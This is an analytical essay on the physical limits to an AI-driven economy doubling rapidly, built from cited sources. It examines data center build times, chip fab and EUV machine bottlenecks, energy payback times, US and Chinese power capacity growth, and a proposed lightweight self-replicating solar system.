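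AI data centers are probably the best-documented large construction projects of 2025 and 2026, because Epoch AI tracks them with satellite images and permits. The construction times below come mainly from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). The AI company xAI built Colossus 1 and 2 in Memphis, and Stargate is a group of seven US sites for OpenAI.

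| Project | Power | Time from start of construction |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | about 300 MW | 4 months |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | 239 MW for computers | 8 months |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 946 MW for computers | under 16 months |
| Stargate Abilene, first building | part of the site | 16 months |
| Stargate Abilene, whole site | 824 MW for computers | about 26 months |
| Five later Stargate sites | 1.2–2.2 GW each, cooling included | about 3 years (projected) |

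xAI built its Colossus 1 data center in 122 days, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* mentions that the company had heard it would take two years. Even if builders could finish every factory and power plant in 122 days, an economy that doubled every month would need its capital to produce output equal to its own value about every eight days.

xAI had a head start on Colossus 2. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* dates the project from March 2025, when the company bought a warehouse of a million square feet. Even so, the project ran late. In November 2025 xAI was projecting twelve months from the start of construction to a gigawatt of total power, and on Epoch AI's estimates it took between 13 and 16.

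Fitting out a building after its shell is finished takes a substantial part of the total construction time. Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a completed roof to first operation, for interior work, server racks and networking. Epoch AI (2026) expects the first building at a site in Texas, due in February 2027, to start running six months after that date.

Ordinary data center projects take years. The shell takes 18 to 24 months to build in most US markets, and the average wait for power is four years, according to Lovely's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis warns that more than four years can pass between buying the land and delivering the data center.

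Announced opening dates are a poor guide to when data centers will be finished. Nearly 600 US projects, totaling over 30 gigawatts, once had announced opening dates in 2026. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) now forecasts about 200 openings and 10 gigawatts for that year. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center*, which also relies on SynMax's satellite data, reports that major projects for Microsoft and OpenAI are missing their deadlines by more than three months.

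### Do bigger projects take longer?

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in an AI lab's computing adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Renting up to $30 million of chips takes almost no time, and buying up to $1 billion of them takes about half a year. A $3 billion data center takes one to two years. At $10–30 billion, a lab needs a very large site and perhaps its own power plant, which takes two to three years. At $300 billion, it needs new chip factories, which take four to five years.

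That is four to five extra years for a ten-thousandfold increase in spending, so the arithmetic is correct. But most of the extra time comes from switching to a different kind of project rather than building a larger version of the same kind. The estimate is also rough, since the same article elsewhere gives eight months per tenfold increase and allows that four months is plausible.

Evidence since then is mixed. SynMax studied 138 US data centers due to open in 2025 and found that large campuses were built at least as fast as small ones, and that the median building time had fallen by five months. However, large campuses made up 94% of the sample, leaving few small ones for comparison. xAI's two sites fit Epoch AI's rule almost perfectly. Colossus 2 has about eleven times the computing power of Colossus 1 and took about eleven months longer to reach its capacity. But two projects are too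 few to establish a rule, and part of Colossus 2 was running after eight months.

The slowdown that Epoch AI expected has not yet appeared. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

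There is little reason to expect lags to grow by a year with every tenfold expansion of the whole economy. A lab that wants ten times as much computing soon runs into suppliers too small to serve it, but an economy can grow tenfold by building ten times as many factories of the same size at once, as long as its suppliers grow at the same pace. If lags did grow with the economy in this way, steady exponential growth would be impossible. An economy that began by doubling yearly with a six-month lag would need 1.4 years per doubling after growing tenfold, and 1.8 years after growing a hundredfold.

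### Which delays count

A new plant goes through design, permits, a wait for equipment, construction and commissioning. Design time should shrink the most under full automation, because design is mental work and builders can reuse the result. SynMax attributes the recent speed-up partly to standardized modular designs, which spare engineers from starting again at each site.

Binder excludes permit time and counts only the time needed to make equipment, not the time customers wait for it. Skeptics would reply that real projects have to wait for both permits and equipment deliveries.

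Permit times vary widely because they depend on political choices rather than physical limits. Federal environmental reviews in the United States averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, according to Epoch AI's article on lead times. In Shanghai, local officials designed the construction plan for Tesla's battery factory and reviewed each intermediate step.

Permits also tie up little capital, because a company can apply before it spends much, but the company has to anticipate its needs years ahead. If an economy doubles every year and approval takes four and a half years, companies have to apply now for about 23 times as much construction as they are doing today. Officials would have to review all of these applications, and would presumably find the amount of planned construction hard to believe.

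Binder notes that a large power transformer takes about three months to make, although buyers may wait years for one. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* treats such backorders, for both transformers and gas turbines, as a serious threat to growth in AI. For an economy already growing at a steady rate, Binder is right to count the manufacturing time and leave out the wait. No steel has been used on a transformer that is still in the queue, so the wait ties up no resources, and a long queue just means that there are too few transformer factories.

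If the rest of a data center is finished while it waits for a transformer, billions of dollars sit idle and the whole wait adds to construction time. Coordinating suppliers would also get harder as growth sped up. If the economy doubles every month, a supplier whose expansion is one month late has only half the capacity its customers need. Binder's method assumes that suppliers are never late. It also leaves out today's queues, which would mainly affect the first doubling.

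Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* suggests that component suppliers can expand more easily than people think, and that construction labor may be the tighter limit. The Abilene site employs over 5,000 people for 1.2 gigawatts, so 100 gigawatts would take about 417,000 workers at the same ratio. The United States has about 800,000 electricians in total. The labor shortage would end once there were enough robots to do the work.

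Builders probably also tolerate today's delays partly because they cost little relative to a data center's value. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins et al.) estimates that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million, a little over 5% of its value. In an economy that doubles every year, a data center that opens a year late is half as large relative to the economy as it would have been if it had opened on time. Builders would then pay for night shifts, spare parts and duplicate equipment that aren't worth the money today.

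### Steps that nobody can hurry

Part 3 of Binder's series gives each industry its own lags. It assumes that there are no permits or queues and that robot crews work around the clock, as fast as the best projects so far. These lags reduce the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.68, which corresponds to an average lag of under three months in the one-sector formula.

Some steps depend on chemistry or biology and take the same time however many robots are available. Precast concrete cures for about two weeks. Heat-resistant furnace linings also have to cure, chemical plants have to condition their catalysts, and some drugs need cell cultures that grow for one to two months. Chip factories also have slow steps. An airframe takes nine to twelve months to build and a ship's hull about twelve, but more robots might speed up much of that work.

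Builders can sometimes work around a slow step. In 2025 Meta began installing AI chips in climate-controlled tents while the concrete for its permanent buildings was still curing, and SynMax recorded one of these projects as the fastest of the year. But SynMax considers the method riskier to operate and excludes it from its medians. Meta's eleven projects were also slower overall than the industry average.

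Waiting two weeks for concrete to cure raises the required yield on capital by less than 3% if the economy doubles every year, but by almost 40% if it doubles every month. With ordinary manufacturing, steel takes about three days to make and most goods take one to three weeks. If a machine's parts take two weeks to make and assembly takes two more, about a month passes before the machine can ship. Binder assumes that automation could cut most of these production times to a third.

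## How fast chip production can expand

A slow chip industry may hold back a digital-mind economy less than it seems, because an economy that doubled every year would need to put a fairly small part of its effort into chips. Advanced chips take months to make, while most manufactured goods take one to three weeks. Their factories take years to build, and only one company sells the lithography machines they need. Many people therefore expect chips to limit a digital-mind economy more than steel or concrete would, and in 2026 chip production did become the main limit on the growth of AI computing.

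### From wafer to working chip

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Machines in a fab build circuits on the wafer in layers, as many as a hundred for a modern chip. For each layer, a lithography machine prints a pattern with light, and other machines etch it, lay down films a few atoms thick, implant elements such as boron or phosphorus to control where current can flow, and polish the surface flat for the next layer. According to Arena Magazine's *Teaching sand to think*, a leading-edge chip requires thousands of these steps. The fab then tests the wafer, and the working chips go to packaging.

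A wafer can spend months in the fab, and three months is a convenient round figure. The share of its chips that work is called the yield, and at a yield of 70% the fab throws away three chips in ten. Yield improves slowly because the manufacturing steps interact in ways nobody can fully simulate. A change in step 50 may cause defects in step 350, and engineers find out only by running real wafers. An engineer who develops AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States says that leading-edge fabs have historically needed one to two years to get yields up. At three months per run, that allows only four to eight consecutive rounds of trial and error, although a fab can run many experiments side by side.

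### What a second fab requires

To double output, chipmakers need a second set of nearly everything. Most of the figures below are the Samsung engineer's.

| What has to expand | Cost or current output | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced fab | $10–25 billion | 2–4 years |
| EUV machine | about $300 million each | 12–18 months from order; 7–9 months to assemble and install |
| Yield of a new leading-edge process | – | 1–2 years |
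| Technicians | 90,000 too few by one forecast | 8–10 weeks for basic training, 2 years for a full qualification |
| A finished wafer | – | about 3 months |

*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, estimates that building a fab takes two to four years and sometimes longer, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three to five. The construction work takes about 18 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, so roughly half the American time seems to have little to do with physical limits.

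Much of a fab building is clean room, where a cubic foot of air may contain no more than 10 or 100 particles half a micron across or larger. According to CNAS, a main reason production of logic chips and memory responds slowly to demand is that clean rooms take years to build. Most of a fab's cost, though, is in the hundreds or thousands of machines inside it.

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made in separate fabs and takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate the market. Chipmakers used to get more memory out of each wafer every few years, but that progress has stalled over the past decade, so making more memory now mostly requires building more fabs. Advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the logic, was the most constrained part of the supply chain in 2023. Capacity has expanded a great deal since then,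 and by 2026 analysts described packaging as "tight but easing", which shows that investment can ease a bottleneck within about three years.

### How many EUV machines ASML can make

The Dutch company ASML makes all the world's EUV machines. Each one weighs about 180 tons and contains exceptionally precise optics and other specialized parts made by suppliers, so ASML can't expand production much faster than those suppliers can.

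In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65. The Samsung engineer correctly gives this as yearly output in some places but as quarterly output in others. ASML planned to make 30% more in 2027 and possibly another 30% in 2028, which would be about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. Its older immersion machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light. ASML can make around 130 of these a year and had the same percentage increases in mind for them.

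Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that by October customers were asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, and ASML was looking for ways to go beyond the 30% increase for 2028.

At 30% a year, production of EUV machines doubles every 2.6 years. Compare this with what the growth forecasts would need if chips went on using EUV in the same way:

| | ASML's July plan | Yearly doubling | Monthly doubling |
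|---|---|---|---|
| Machines per year at the start | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| One year later | 85 | 130 | 266,000 |
| Two years later | 110 | 260 | about a billion |

ASML also sells upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers. Intel is already using a newer type of machine for high-volume production of some processors, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Upgrades and new models might turn a 30% increase in machines into a somewhat larger increase in wafers, but the increase would still be far below a factor of 4,096.

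### Why AI computing is growing so much faster than that

CNAS reports that production of AI computing is growing more than threefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold is growing about 2.5-fold a year, and Shiller cites an estimate that Nvidia's capacity to supply leading chips has doubled every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year. All three rates are much faster than the 30% growth in the machines that print the chips.

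The growth has three sources, which multiply together:

growth in AI computing = growth in wafers × growth in computing per wafer × growth in AI's share of wafers

The industry association SEMI projects that capacity for advanced chips will grow 14% a year. Suppose computing per wafer grows 30% a year, roughly the rate at which performance per dollar, a similar but not identical measure, has improved. If total AI computing grows 2.5-fold a year, the remaining growth comes from an increase in AI's share of wafers.

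| Source of growth | Yearly growth | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| More advanced wafers | 1.14-fold | Shortages of fabs, machines or materials |
| More computing per wafer | 1.3-fold | Physical limits on chips |
| Larger AI share of wafers | 1.7-fold | AI has all the wafers |
| Total | 2.5-fold | |

This split is rough, but on any plausible numbers AI's rising share of wafers contributes a lot. AI had plenty of room to take wafers from other products because it started small. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) estimated that in early 2023 Nvidia's yearly output of AI chips needed very roughly 20,000 wafers. Phones used far more, so AI companies could expand by outbidding phone makers for time in existing fabs.

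AI's share of advanced wafers can't keep growing 1.7-fold a year for much longer. If AI used a quarter of them today, its share would reach 100% in about two and a half years. After that, the other two sources of growth would increase AI computing capacity 1.14 × 1.3 = 1.48-fold a year, doubling it every 21 months. If wafer production grew by 30% a year instead of 14%, capacity would double every 16 months. Today's seven-month doubling of AI computing capacity is therefore poor evidence that chip production can double every year.

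AI is already reducing the supply of chips for other products. It now accounts for most of the demand for DRAM, the standard type of working memory, and analysts expected shortages and higher prices to shrink the PC market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips, was using about 70% of its 3-nanometer chip capacity in early 2025. By late 2025 it was using near or above 100%, partly because it was postponing maintenance.

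The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030. Part of its reasoning is that leading companies can claim a larger fraction of the world's AI chips, of which a single company may own 10–40%. Claiming a larger fraction would allow bigger training runs, but it wouldn't increase the world's total supply of computing.

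Spending on AI computing is growing quickly too. In spring 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for the year, most of it on AI. Epoch AI, cited by CNAS, found that the largest cloud companies quadrupled their capital spending in roughly the three years after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, doubling it about every 18 months. In October, Evertiq reported that ASML's customers kept raising their demand forecasts, mainly because they expected AI investment to be large and long-lasting. Chipmakers have been slower to increase their spending. TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, which limits chip production in 2026 because new fabs take years to build.

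### The Samsung engineer's estimate

The Samsung engineer also asked how much faster chip production would grow if AI could do all desk work at ten times human speed. The answer was about 20–30% faster over the next two to three years. Advanced capacity would then grow by 16.8–18.2% a year instead of 14%, and would double in 4.1–4.5 years instead of 5.3.

In this account, AI would help a lot with planning, process engineering and tracing the causes of defects, and might shorten fab construction by three to six months. But concrete would still have to cure, wafers would still take months to process, ASML's suppliers would still have to make the optics, and new equipment would still need weeks or months of test runs to reveal faults that appear only with time. Humanoid robots would hardly change the result, because advanced fabs already run almost automatically and need people mainly for maintenance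 and repair. Perfectly reliable robots might raise an existing fab's output by less than 1%.

The engineer is 70–80% confident about which bottlenecks matter but much less confident about what such an AI could do. He or she calls the 20–30% figure "ultimately a guess". Much of the data that would settle the matter is proprietary.

The description of the bottlenecks is more convincing than the growth rate. No calculation connects the months saved to the 20–30%. If chipmakers kept starting the same number of fabs each year, finishing each one six months sooner would bring all of them forward by six months, and after that capacity would grow at 14% again. If chipmakers started many more fabs, capacity could eventually grow far faster than 18%. The 14% baseline reflects how much cautious companies want to invest, and ASML has since decided to raise its output by 30% a year without any help from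 superhuman planners. (Its yearly output isn't the same as the world's wafer capacity, because each new machine adds to a large existing stock.)

The argument about robots also mostly concerns running existing fabs. A growing economy would need robots to build new fabs, optics workshops and factories for every other tool. This could make an enormous difference over ten years, but it makes little difference over the two or three years the estimate covers, because nearly all the chips in that period will come from fabs already standing or under construction.

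The engineer would change this view if, for example, ASML went from making 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years, which would mean doubling output every 15 months. ASML planned in July to make about 110 a year by 2028, which is far short of that, but its output is still useful to watch.

### A ceiling for 2034

*Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, 2025) examines how far AI chip manufacturing could expand in a decade. It finds that shortages of skilled people make it unlikely that manufacturing capacity alone will bring cumulative computing above 10^36 operations by 2034, though a significant expansion is still plausible.

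Shiller estimates that recent world output of AI chips is equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia Blackwell chips. At roughly 4 PFLOP/s each, those chips could do about 6 × 10^29 operations in a year, so the ceiling of 10^36 is more than a million times as much. Reaching it by 2034 would take about twenty doublings, or one every five to six months. Computing that doubled every month would reach the ceiling in less than two years, while computing that doubled every year would still be far below it in 2034.

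A shortage of skilled workers also limits chip production much more in today's economy than it would in one run by digital minds. The Irish Times' *Chipmakers facing a crisis due to shortages of engineers and technicians* (2024) describes how such shortages were undermining the belief that more chip capacity was simply a matter of money. But if one digital mind could learn to service a lithography machine, its owner could copy it. Building robots with good enough hands would then be another hardware problem, but probably an easier one than training 90,000 people.

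### Why a slow chip industry may not matter much

A commenter under Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that doubling cutting-edge chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, and that doing so every year with current technology could be tricky, but still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion. Binder, replying as djbinder, distinguished between how fast an economy can grow from today's mix of factories and how fast it could grow once it had the best mix. In the second case, Binder didn't see how chips could be the bottleneck, because they are a small part of the capital such an economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost, and a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times.

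Building more fabs in parallel can make up for production lags in an economy that doubles every year, but not in one that doubles every month. Suppose chip production takes three years from start to finish. Under the lag formula, yearly doubling means the industry must start 2^3 = 8 times as much capacity as it is finishing. This eightfold burden on chips alone should slow growth less than Binder's test, which made all robots and computing ten times as expensive and still left the economy doubling in about 18 months. With monthly doubling, the same lag means the industry must start 2^36, or about 70 billion, times as much capacity as it is finishing.

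Binder concedes some of the weak points in this reply. Binder says that the chip question had not been investigated in detail and that the tables could hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. Binder also assumes that a digital mind needs about as much computing as a human brain, and accepts that growth could be considerably slower if minds needed a thousand times more, but expects the cost to fall before long. The faster growth rates also rely on running plants harder than today, and TSMC's most advanced lines have no spare capacity left.

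Another suggestion in the discussion was that EUV might be hard to expand quickly, while older kinds of chip would be much easier. Fabs can make 12-nanometer chips with DUV machines alone. Computer architects have estimated that going from 12 to 3 nanometers makes a chip of the same size at most 2.9 times faster on typical AI work, and that a specialized 12-nanometer design could beat Nvidia's A100 and H100, which use newer processes. If that is right, losing access to EUV would set an economy back by perhaps one or two doublings of computing, which is modest if computing doubles every year. Older chips would still need clean rooms, wafers, memory and DUV machines, and ASML plans to increase DUV output no faster than EUV.

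### Can money speed it up?

The commenter wasn't persuaded, and thought everything depended on whether vastly more spending could make up for the difficulty of expanding a very complex industry with long lead times. Chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling instead of the first. Neither side offered data on this.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that expanding chip production quickly is unusually expensive. Its two-year timescale for expanding computing means that computing can grow by roughly 50% a year before the extra costs become significant. Above that threshold, the extra costs rise with about the fourth power of speed, compared with the square for ordinary capital, so expanding twice as fast would multiply them by 16 instead of 4. Doubling every year is only about 1.4 times the threshold rate and would make the extra costs about four times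 as large. Doubling every month is nearly 17 times the threshold rate and would make them tens of thousands of times as large. The exponent is an assumption, with a range of 3 to 5, so these figures are more an illustration of the model's assumptions than evidence for them.

Recent experience suggests that strong financial incentives do expand chip production, but slowly. Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025, yet the chief executive of SK Hynix said the shortage could last until 2030. Part of the reason is that manufacturers are afraid of overbuilding. The memory business had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, and repeated gluts bankrupted most of them. TSMC's chief executive has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real. Epoch AI notes that investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief when Sam Altman of OpenAI tried to raise $7 trillion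 for AI infrastructure in early 2024.

If the economy were visibly doubling every year, chipmakers would have much less fear of weak demand, since any new fab would have customers. Past chip shortages therefore probably understate how fast the industry could expand if its owners were sure of demand, though nobody has measured by how much. Fabs would still take two years to build.

*Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth from a semiconductor-industry perspective* observes that chipmakers have used better hardware in their own work for decades and have outgrown the world economy, but their growth has never become explosive. However, people still did much of that work, and better chips didn't increase the number of people. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers what would happen if robots built and ran the fabs as well. It gives roughly an 80%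 chance that this feedback loop alone could sustain accelerating progress, setting aside obstacles such as regulation. It also expects this loop to be the last one automated, and the slowest because each round requires new fabs. In one of its scenarios, progress begins at about the pace of 2020–2024 and only later speeds up to a doubling time of months or less.

### Three months in an economy that doubles monthly

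Even with unlimited fabs, a wafer would take time to process. If chip output doubles every month and a wafer takes three months, fabs have to start eight times as many wafers as they finish, because the wafers started today must supply an economy eight times as large as today's. Unfinished wafers would equal about ten months of output at the current rate, compared with three months in an industry with constant output. If output doubled yearly, fabs would only have to start 19% more wafers than they finish.

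If automation cut processing time from three months to one, the kind of reduction Binder assumes for most production times, the factor of eight would fall to two.

Rapid growth would also make yield a problem, because most fabs would be new. If the industry doubled every month, half its fabs would be less than a month old, and only one in 4,096 would have been open for a year. Leading-edge fabs now take one or two years to raise their yields, and almost none would have had that long. New fabs could avoid most of this problem by copying a mature process exactly, but they would have to give up improvements to the process. Copying would be worthwhile even if the industry doubled every year, since half of all fabs would still be in their first year.

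Fab construction is the biggest obstacle to expanding this fast. A fab takes 18 months to build in Taiwan, so at that speed an industry doubling every month would have to start building 2^18 (about 262,000) fabs for each one it opened.

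## How fast power supply can expand

A digital-mind economy runs on energy, so its power supply has to double about as often as it does. Binder finds that with today's solar panels, the electricity supply is the slowest part of the economy to reproduce, and the economy can double only about every 17 months. A much lighter solar power system could in principle double in 16 days, but nobody has built one, and covering all the earth's land with it would allow only eight or nine doublings.

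### Energy payback time

A power source's energy payback time is how long it has to run to deliver the energy that people spent on building it. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make from raw materials and produces 10 MJ a day. Its energy payback time is ten days. If all the energy from such panels goes into making more panels, each one pays for a tenth of a new panel every day, so their number can grow by at most 10% a day. In general,

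λ ≤ 1 ÷ energy payback time

and the doubling time can't be shorter than 0.693 times the energy payback time, which is about a week for this panel.

The limit applies to the whole economy that runs on the panels, however cheap robots, chips and minds become. Heavy industry can't avoid it by using energy more efficiently, because the best iron and aluminum plants already use only about twice the physical minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio.

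Large solar farms with today's silicon panels take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them. Based on that figure alone, an economy running on them couldn't double in less than about eight months.

### Which industry pays back most slowly

Part 4 of Binder's series applies the same idea to every industry. Steel mills, for example, need steel, and so do the machines and trucks that serve them. An industry's payback time is how long its capital must run to make enough of the industry's own product to replace that capital, counting what its suppliers use. Binder again assumes emergency utilization, with robots and computers as workers, and excludes capital that only human workers need.

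| Industry | Payback time, today's energy sources | Payback time, all-electric economy with today's solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 19 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Maximum growth rate of the whole economy (λ)** | **1.15** | **0.48** |

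With solar panels, electricity generation takes about 1.6 years to pay back, which by itself limits the economy's growth rate to 0.64 a year. The needs of all the other industries lower it further, to 0.48. With today's energy sources the economy could double in about seven months. (Energy is not the only limit even then, since Binder finds that free energy would raise the rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5.)

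The jump from 30 days to 19 months makes solar power look worse than it is. Much of the energy needed to build a power plant today comes from coal or gas burned in steelworks and cement kilns, so it isn't counted as electricity, whereas in the all-electric economy all of it is. The growth rate of the whole economy is a fairer comparison, and it falls by a little more than half.

Even that may be too large a fall. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* tests the same switch in a different way, by breaking down the cost of each type of power plant into steel, electronics, construction and so on, and its results are milder:

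| Source of all electricity, at projected 2030 costs | Growth rate λ (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels, today's extraction costs | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Solar, no storage | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Wind | 0.65 | 13 months |
| Fossil fuels, oil and gas five times as costly to extract | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

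At 2023 costs, solar without storage lowers growth by less than a quarter, from 0.79 to 0.61. It isn't obvious why the two calculations differ so much, so the 0.48 is best treated as rough.

Storage is the bigger problem in this second table. Four hours of batteries wouldn't keep a factory running all night, let alone through a cloudy week, and adding more batteries would slow growth further. But each row assumes a single power source, and a real grid would need less storage because it would mix several.

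### How long fossil fuels could last

Fossil fuels allow the fastest growth in both tables, but oil would soon run short. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels so far, and roughly 1,500 billion more are recoverable. Binder estimates that about a third of the oil used so far, or some 500 billion barrels, went into building the capital that exists today. Doubling that capital would take another 500 billion, plus whatever trucks, chemical plants and furnaces use in the meantime, for a total of 700 to 1,000 billion. The remaining oil is enough for roughly one doubling, but an economy five times today's size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels.

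The last of the oil would be expensive to extract. Oil from onshore fields in the Middle East breaks even at about $27 a barrel, compared with $65 for Canadian-style oil sands and $90 for the Arctic.

Natural gas would last longer, because people have used only about 16% of it. Binder expects it to become a serious constraint when the capital stock is eight to ten times as large as today's, or after about three doublings. Coal would last far longer. Chemical plants can also turn coal or gas into oil. This would relieve the oil shortage, but it would take extra equipment and release even more carbon dioxide.

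Binder rules out large-scale coal power because it would be catastrophic for the climate. That is an excellent reason not to use it, but it isn't a physical barrier. A government racing a rival might well burn coal and gas for the first few doublings while its factories built better power sources.

### What the United States and China are building

According to the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), developers added 53 gigawatts (GW) of US generating capacity in 2025, the most since 2002, and planned 86 GW for 2026. The plans included 43.4 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries, 11.8 GW of wind and 6.3 GW of gas, leaving only about half a gigawatt for all other sources, including nuclear.

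*So Much Solar* (Gearino, 2026) reports that developers opened 11.5 GW of solar, 8.2 GW of batteries and 2.7 GW of fossil-fuel plants from January to June. This was only about a quarter of the solar capacity and a third of the batteries planned for the year.

Solar and batteries are still growing fast by the standards of the power industry. US solar capacity was up 20% on the previous summer, according to DiGangi's *Solar capacity up 20% from last summer* (2026). Battery capacity grew 48.6% in the twelve months to September, to 55.7 GW, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA* (2026), and developers planned another 24.3 GW over the following year. However, batteries only store electricity, so other sources have to generate it.

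Developers are also planning more gas plants. Taylor and Reolfi (2026), in *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, find that planned gas capacity is now comparable to planned solar and wind after adjusting for how many hours each kind of plant runs. In 2025 developers canceled 2.9% of planned fossil-fuel capacity and 4.7% of planned clean capacity. But a shortage of gas turbines could delay many of the new gas plants.

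Transformers are also on backorder, and CSIS reported in early 2025 that the median new project in 2023 had waited more than five years for a grid connection. US electricity demand had hardly grown for two decades, and utilities and regulators had been adapting to slower growth since the 1970s. In CSIS's most aggressive scenario, generative AI needs 84 GW by 2030, about 11% of US peak demand in 2024. CSIS considers supplying that power a more serious challenge than paying for the data centers or making the chips. If US peak demand doubled in one year, the country would have to add about nine times the 84 GW in that year.

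China is adding generating capacity much faster than the United States. It had 4,160 GW at the end of October 2026, up 10.9% in a year, according to official figures in 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). The increase was about 410 GW, nearly eight times what the United States added in 2025 and more than half of US peak demand. About three-quarters of the new capacity was solar and wind.

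| | Growth in the latest year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| US battery capacity | 48.6% | 21 months |
| US solar capacity | 20% | 3.8 years |
| China, wind capacity | 20% | 3.8 years |
| China, solar capacity | 16.3% | 4.6 years |
| China, all generating capacity | 10.9% | 6.7 years |
| China, electricity generated | 1.8% | 39 years |

The last row comes from 第一财经's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026), which links to official data on the output of larger producers from January to October. In those months the average Chinese power plant ran for the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full power, about a third of the time and 8% less than a year earlier. This is partly because the new solar and wind farms run at full power for fewer hours than coal plants do. Still, China seems to be adding power plants faster than it finds uses for them, so its record probably understates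 how fast it could build if it were short of power. Its capacity growth has also slowed, from 14.2% in April to 10.9% in October, according to earlier headlines in 每日经济新闻 and the 第一财经 article.

None of these rates comes close to doubling every year, though energy payback would allow faster growth. Panels that generate the energy used to make them within a year could double in number in eight months if all their output went into making more panels. Solar capacity in both countries takes about four or five years to double because buyers also have to recover their money. That takes several times as long as recovering the energy, since labor and equipment make up most of the cost. Full automation would remove much of the labor cost, and turbine backorders and grid queues might clear as suppliers expanded, but the energy needed to make a silicon panel would remain.

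### A solar system designed to copy itself

Ordinary solar panels are heavy because they have to survive about 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, nearly all panels are new, so the material that makes them last beyond a year or so is mostly wasted. (Binder's interview with Moorhouse also covers why cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit such an economy.) Part 4 of Binder's series therefore examines how little energy it would take to build a complete solar power system if every part only had to last one year.

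The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimeter thick, similar to the sheeting that farmers spread over fields. A machine unrolls it on the ground, and steel staples hold it down. It contains two light-absorbing layers, one for visible light and one for infrared, both made of perovskite, a family of crystals that work well in extremely thin films. A square meter weighs about 100 grams, roughly a hundredth of the weight of an ordinary panel, and takes about 4 MJ of energy to make. At a sunny site, that square meter receives 200 watts of sunlight and delivers 40 watts of electricity, averaged over day and night.

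Every hectare of panels has a converter that raises the voltage for transmission. Aluminum lines on steel towers carry the power 1,000 km at 500,000 volts. The system stores energy for the night in iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metallic iron when charging and let it rust again when discharging. These batteries return only about 55% of the energy put into them, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion, but they take roughly a tenth as much energy to make because the ore takes so little energy to obtain.

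| Part of the system | Energy to make it, per watt delivered |
|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 MJ |
| Cables, converters and transmission lines | 0.57 MJ |
| Storage | 0.17 MJ |
| Total | 0.90 MJ |

One watt running for a day delivers 0.0864 MJ, so the system takes 0.90 ÷ 0.0864 = 10.4 days to deliver as much energy as it took to build. Most of that energy goes into building the transmission system. If the factories stood next to the panels, the time would be about four days, and with 3,000 km of transmission it would be 28. Better manufacturing processes could shorten it somewhat. If every material took only the thermodynamic minimum energy to make, the time for the 1,000 km system would be 3.4 days.

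In principle, fossil and nuclear plants could also produce, within days or weeks, as much energy as was used to build them. Binder chooses solar because fossil fuels are limited and polluting, while nuclear plants are large and take a long time to build.

This is a design calculation for a system nobody has built. Manufacturers don't yet make double-layer perovskite cells on a large scale, and the best laboratory cells reach 28% efficiency. Binder assumes 25% for whole panels under standard test conditions, or about 20% in the field after losses from dust, heat and wiring. Researchers have run the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours, far less than a year (8,760 hours). Binder allows for decades of engineering progress. He worked out the parts list with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

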